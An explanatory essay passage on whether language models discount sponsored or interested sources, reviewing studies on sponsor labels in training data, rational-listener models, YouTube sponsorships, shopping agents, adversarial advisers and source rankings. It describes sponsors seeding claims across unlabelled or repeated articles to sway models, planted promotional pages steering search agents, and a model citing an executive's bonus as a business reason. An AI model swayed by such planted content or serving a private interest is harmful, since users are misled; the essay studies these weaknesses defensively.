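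Selective text is harder still, because every sentence in it may be true. Suppose a Norvane article accurately reports that three families in Ellery halved their heating bills, while a survey of 200 homes found an average saving of 15%. A model trained on the article might tell users to expect to save half. The "paid" label can predict this mistake only if the training data also includes the survey or something like it. A dataset builder could add documents that compare sponsored claims with independent results, which would serve the same purpose as the questions in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage. Their experiment used about 1,000 definitions for each tag, so the builder could need thousands of comparisons.

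Sponsors could also exploit this way of learning. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, the model came to trust newspapers that agreed with other texts about invented people, so the claims had no independent truth to match. If Norvane placed its claims in enough unlabelled articles, its labelled articles would seem well supported, and the model might learn to trust the label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of the same risk with conspiracy theories that appear often in training data.

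Slocum and colleagues' success with pretending suggests another approach. A developer could turn each sponsored article into a training conversation in which the model writes as Norvane's copywriter. The model might then learn how Norvane promotes heat pumps without believing the promotion, but it might not learn the price or the length of the warranty either.

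## How models weigh sponsors and sources named in the prompt

The models that learned to treat false documents as true despite a warning could still identify the warning when asked about those documents. This suggests putting sponsor labels in the prompt, where the model processes them while answering, which would take less work than labeling the training data. If models already discount a claim when the prompt shows who gains from it, dataset builders may not need to label anything.

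Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested models for this kind of motivational vigilance.

### How a rational listener discounts advice

As their standard, Wu and colleagues used a model of a rational listener from cognitive science. The listener assumes that a speaker weighs two rewards when choosing what to say:

R = λ × R_L + (1 − λ) × R_S

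R_L is what the listener gains by acting on the advice, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, and one with λ = 0 cares only about personal gain. The speaker tends to choose statements with a higher expected reward:

P(statement) ∝ exp(β × expected R)

A higher β means the speaker picks the more rewarding statement more consistently. The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer from the advice how good the recommended option probably is.

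Suppose a heat pump is equally likely to leave a homeowner $500 better or $500 worse off, and an installer who knows which outcome to expect recommends it. Norvane pays the installer $1,000 for each sale, and nobody earns anything if the installer stays silent. An installer with λ = 0.8 values a good sale at 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 1,000 = $600 and a bad one at −$200, so a recommendation is evidence that the pump is a good buy. With λ = 0.2, the values are $900 and $700, and the installer will almost always recommend the pump. The table gives the probability that a recommended heat pump is a good buy, with β at 0.005 per dollar.

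| Installer | No commission | $1,000 commission |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The listener learns from a sponsor label only that there is a commission. The listener still has to estimate how large the commission is and how benevolent the installer is, and here benevolence matters more.

### Advice in short scenarios

In the first experiment, two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained. The second player had harder images with the same correct answers, and either saw the first player's advice or spied on their real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both roles. Like people in an earlier study, the models changed their guesses less after advice than after a spied answer. They also changed them less when the players were competing than when they were cooperating.

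Reasoning step by step made the models easier to influence. In three of four conditions, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, whereas people had moved about 35%.

The second experiment is closer to sponsorship. A character, such as a stranger or a friend, recommended something in finance, real estate or medicine and had a known incentive. The language models rated the recommended option for all 16 combinations of four characters and four incentives. In separate conversations, they rated how trustworthy each character was and how much each incentive was worth to the speaker. Wu and colleagues put the trust and incentive ratings into the rational model, then correlated its predictions with the language models' ratings of the option.

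| Model | Correlation with rational listener | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

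The first column measures consistency. GPT-4o's ratings of the options rose and fell with its own ratings of trust and incentives, much as a rational listener's would. Its trust ratings could still be wrong. The discount could also still be too small, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. A model that lowered its rating by one point wherever the rational listener lowered it by ten could still have a correlation of 1.

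The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse than the other leading models. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when somebody gave the recommendation directly to the model, but −0.14 when a user had received it and asked the model for help, which is the usual situation for a chatbot. Wu and colleagues ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 or 80 for the others, which makes their averages noisier, and limited the output to 750 tokens, which may have cut some of the reasoning short. Neither limitation explains why the correlation was so much lower when a user asked for help.

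### Real sponsorships on YouTube

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 randomly chosen sponsor segments from YouTube videos. They removed brand and product names from the transcripts so that existing impressions of the product wouldn't affect the models' ratings. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal, each in a separate conversation. The researchers repeated this with a one-sentence reminder to consider the channel's "intentions and incentives" in recommending the product.

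Each range in the table covers four versions of the prompt: with or without step-by-step reasoning, and with the model judging for itself or for a user.

| Model | Correlation, ordinary prompt | Correlation, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The reminder raised all 12 correlations, eight of them by a statistically significant amount. But even at the highest correlation, 0.31, the rational model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings (0.31² ≈ 0.10), compared with 83% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings in the short scenarios.

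Models did worse on longer transcripts. With the reminder in place, GPT-4o's correlation when answering directly for itself was 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero on the longest. Wu and colleagues think the extra material distracts models from the speaker's motives. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks, because six of the 24 correlations in this comparison are zero to about 15 decimal places. Real ratings rarely produce correlations that close to zero, so the fitted rational model may have made the same prediction for every video in those groups.

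A low correlation also doesn't prove that the advertisements fooled the models. In the short scenarios, only the speaker and the incentive varied. On YouTube, every speaker had a sponsor and the products differed, so a model could reasonably rate one higher because the transcript described a better product. The researchers collected just one rating per video, which adds noise. The reminder's effect is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing the same models on the same videos, with and without the reminder. Evidently the models could take motives into account better than they did by default.

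An advertorial of several hundred words is more like a YouTube segment than a two-line scenario. Even if its sponsor label reaches the model, the model may need to be prompted to take the label into account.

### Sponsored tags and sellers' claims

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues ran the most direct test of a sponsor label in the prompt. They built a mock online shop with eight products on a page and asked models to buy one. They attached a "Sponsored" tag or the shop's own "Overall Pick" tag to products at random, and also varied the positions, prices and ratings. The table shows how each tag changes the chance that a model picks a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

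| Model | With "Sponsored" | With "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

All three models penalized the sponsored product, so a label in the prompt can influence a model without special training. The penalty was small enough that, by the study's estimates, an average rating 0.03 to 0.05 stars higher would offset it. A small penalty may be about right, since paying for placement doesn't make a product worse. The models' response to the "Overall Pick" tag is harder to defend, because they treated it as strong evidence of quality even though many shopping platforms earn commissions from sellers and so can have a stake in what they recommend.

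Models are also more likely to choose a product when its seller makes claims about itself. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of products with the same price, rating and specifications, but added a sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With six of the added sentences, models chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset each sentence ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

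Some of this is reasonable, because a claim like "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" is useful if true. But one of the largest premiums came from describing one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which mean the same thing. None of these sentences had a sponsor label, but a vigilant shopper wouldn't need one to be skeptical, since sellers usually write their own listings.

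Users can reduce a sponsor's influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a thirty-token request from the user stopped all twelve models it tested from favouring sponsored products, except when those products were harmful. This seems much more effective than the reminder in the YouTube experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Users also have to suspect a sponsor before they would think to ask.

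### Warnings about a bad adviser

All the models in the YouTube experiment are now old. Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *Under the Influence: Quantifying Persuasion and Vigilance in Large Language Models*, which shares its main title with the study of influence estimates described earlier. One of the researchers also helped create the rational listener. In their experiment, one model played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, while another gave it advice. The adviser had the solution and instructions either to help or to make the player fail. In some games, the researchers warned the player that the adviser might be trying to mislead it.

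A player gains a point when it ignores bad advice or follows good advice, and loses a point when it follows bad advice or ignores good advice. The vigilance score is the average over games in which the advice could have changed the result, and ranges from −1 to 1.

| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance without warning | Vigilance with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
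| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Skill at the puzzles didn't protect models from bad advice. Grok 4 Fast could solve nearly all of them alone, but it often followed bad advice and failed. When models failed puzzles they could solve alone, they generally used fewer tokens than when playing alone, as if they had followed the advice instead of planning for themselves. The warning worked much like a label in the prompt, and how much it helped depended heavily on the model. It greatly raised Gemini's score but barely changed DeepSeek-R1's.

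On average, players solved 88% of the puzzles with a helpful adviser and 37% with a malicious one they had not been warned about. When they solved a puzzle despite malicious advice, they generally used more tokens than when playing alone. Robinson and colleagues conclude that resisting bad advice takes extra computation.

The malicious advisers gain only when the player loses, whereas a sponsor mostly wants a sale and may be selling something good. The puzzles therefore test a cruder kind of vigilance than sponsored text requires. Recent models also differ widely when the influence is commercial. As search agents facing planted promotional pages, 13 models endorsed the promoted item in anywhere from 0% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31.4% (Gemini 3 Flash), according to Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*

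A model can also notice an interest without discounting it. In one case from *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000, lift operating income past a target and earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The study found that models can mention such a bonus and offer it as a business reason for their advice, when they should set it aside as a private interest. Similarly, a model could notice a label that names the payer and still not discount the payer's interest.

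### Ranking sources by type

Models also respond to a source's identity, even when nobody mentions an incentive. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. They first measured the probability that a model gave each answer with neither table attributed to a source. Then they attributed the tables to different invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed.

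In the combined results for all 13 models, governments rank first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

This ranking is sensible for the facts in the test, since a civil registry is more likely to have the right birth date than an anonymous account. But it gives a source the same weight on every subject. In the rational model, the weight depends on R_S, which changes with the claim. A health ministry gains nothing by misreporting a composer's birthday but may gain much by understating deaths in an epidemic. A vigilant reader would accept the ministry's word on the birthday and look for other evidence on the death toll, while a reader with a fixed ranking would accept both, even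 if a hospital nurse contradicted the death toll.

Where a government controls the press, a fixed ranking can favour it twice. The ranking would place both the ministry and the newspaper that prints its script above a dissident's post, although the ministry and the newspaper are one source. It would also place Norvane's paid article in the *Ellery Courier* above a retired engineer's blog, because the article appears under the newspaper's name. Schuster and colleagues accept that institutions "can be captured and lobbied" and don't recommend the ranking as a standard.

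None of the sources in their experiment had an obvious stake, so it doesn't show that models would keep to the ranking when a source has one. GPT-4o and the other leading models in the short scenarios adjusted for incentives stated in the prompt. The danger is greater when a model has to infer a source's interest, as in the territorial-dispute experiment, where retrieving one government's articles made some models' answers depend more on the language of the question.

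Repetition could overturn the ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred its answer to the government's. When two users agreed but their answer appeared in only one table, the models still preferred the government's, so they were responding to the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it. An instruction to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79.2%.

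A sponsor that places the same article on forty sites would benefit from this weakness. A search program could counter it by merging matching passages before the model reads them and listing the sites and any known sponsor once.

### Labelling only at answer time

In *Position*, a paper on companies that tailor web pages to influence chatbots, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want chatbots to disclose commercial connections in the answer itself. A chatbot would display a notice when a page it had retrieved or cited carried a clear signal of such a connection, such as the "sponsored" value on a link, an affiliate code in an address or a machine-readable funding record. This notice is for the user, but a developer could put the same information in the prompt for the model.

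The proposal has advantages over labels in training data. As with retractions, a developer can correct a label without retraining the model. It also relies less on training, since the shopping models discounted sponsored products without being trained to do so.

For retrieved pages, then, labelling at answer time looks like the better choice if the label exists. Often it won't, because few pages use the "sponsored" value and a search program that extracts plain text discards it. Critics object that these labels will be unreliable, and that readers may distrust accurate text merely because it is labelled. Wen and colleagues reply that a chatbot should show a notice only when the signal is clear, with a note that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim wrong. That would reduce false accusations but leave hidden advertisements unmarked.

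The larger gap is in what the model recalls from memory. Chatbots search the web only as needed, so when a user asks whether to get a heat pump, the chatbot may give Norvane's savings figure without retrieving a page that could be labeled. The model usually can't identify where it learned the figure.

What a model learned in training can affect its answer even when it retrieves a page. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, point out that a title or an identifier can trigger associations from pretraining even when the full text is in the prompt. Earlier research cited by Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer retrieved passages that agree with what they have already learned. Wu's team removed brand names and Schuster's team invented facts to keep such knowledge out of their experiments.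 Their results therefore describe models with no prior knowledge of the product or the facts, unlike a model trained on a company's advertisements.

The earlier product-review example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that after reading the ten sponsored articles praising a product, the reader finds one independent review that doesn't praise it. Independent reviewers withhold praise from 80% of bad products and 20% of good ones, so the odds that the product is good fall to a quarter of what they were.

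| What the builder did with the ten articles | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Kept them without labels | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Kept them with labels | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Removed them | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In the first row, a perfectly accurate "independent" label on the review doesn't help, because the calculation already gives the review its full weight. Four such reviews would be needed to bring the probability below 0.5. The second row assumes that a model discounts labelled text during training as this reader does, but the experiments on false documents give good reason to doubt that.

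A developer who labels only at answer time could narrow the gap by making the model search for support before it states any factual claim. The model would then have a page to check, and perhaps a label. But searching every time makes answers slower and more expensive, and on a neglected subject the only pages it finds may be the sponsor's own. The model also has to identify which of its statements need checking, and it may treat a savings figure learned from dozens of unlabelled articles as common knowledge.
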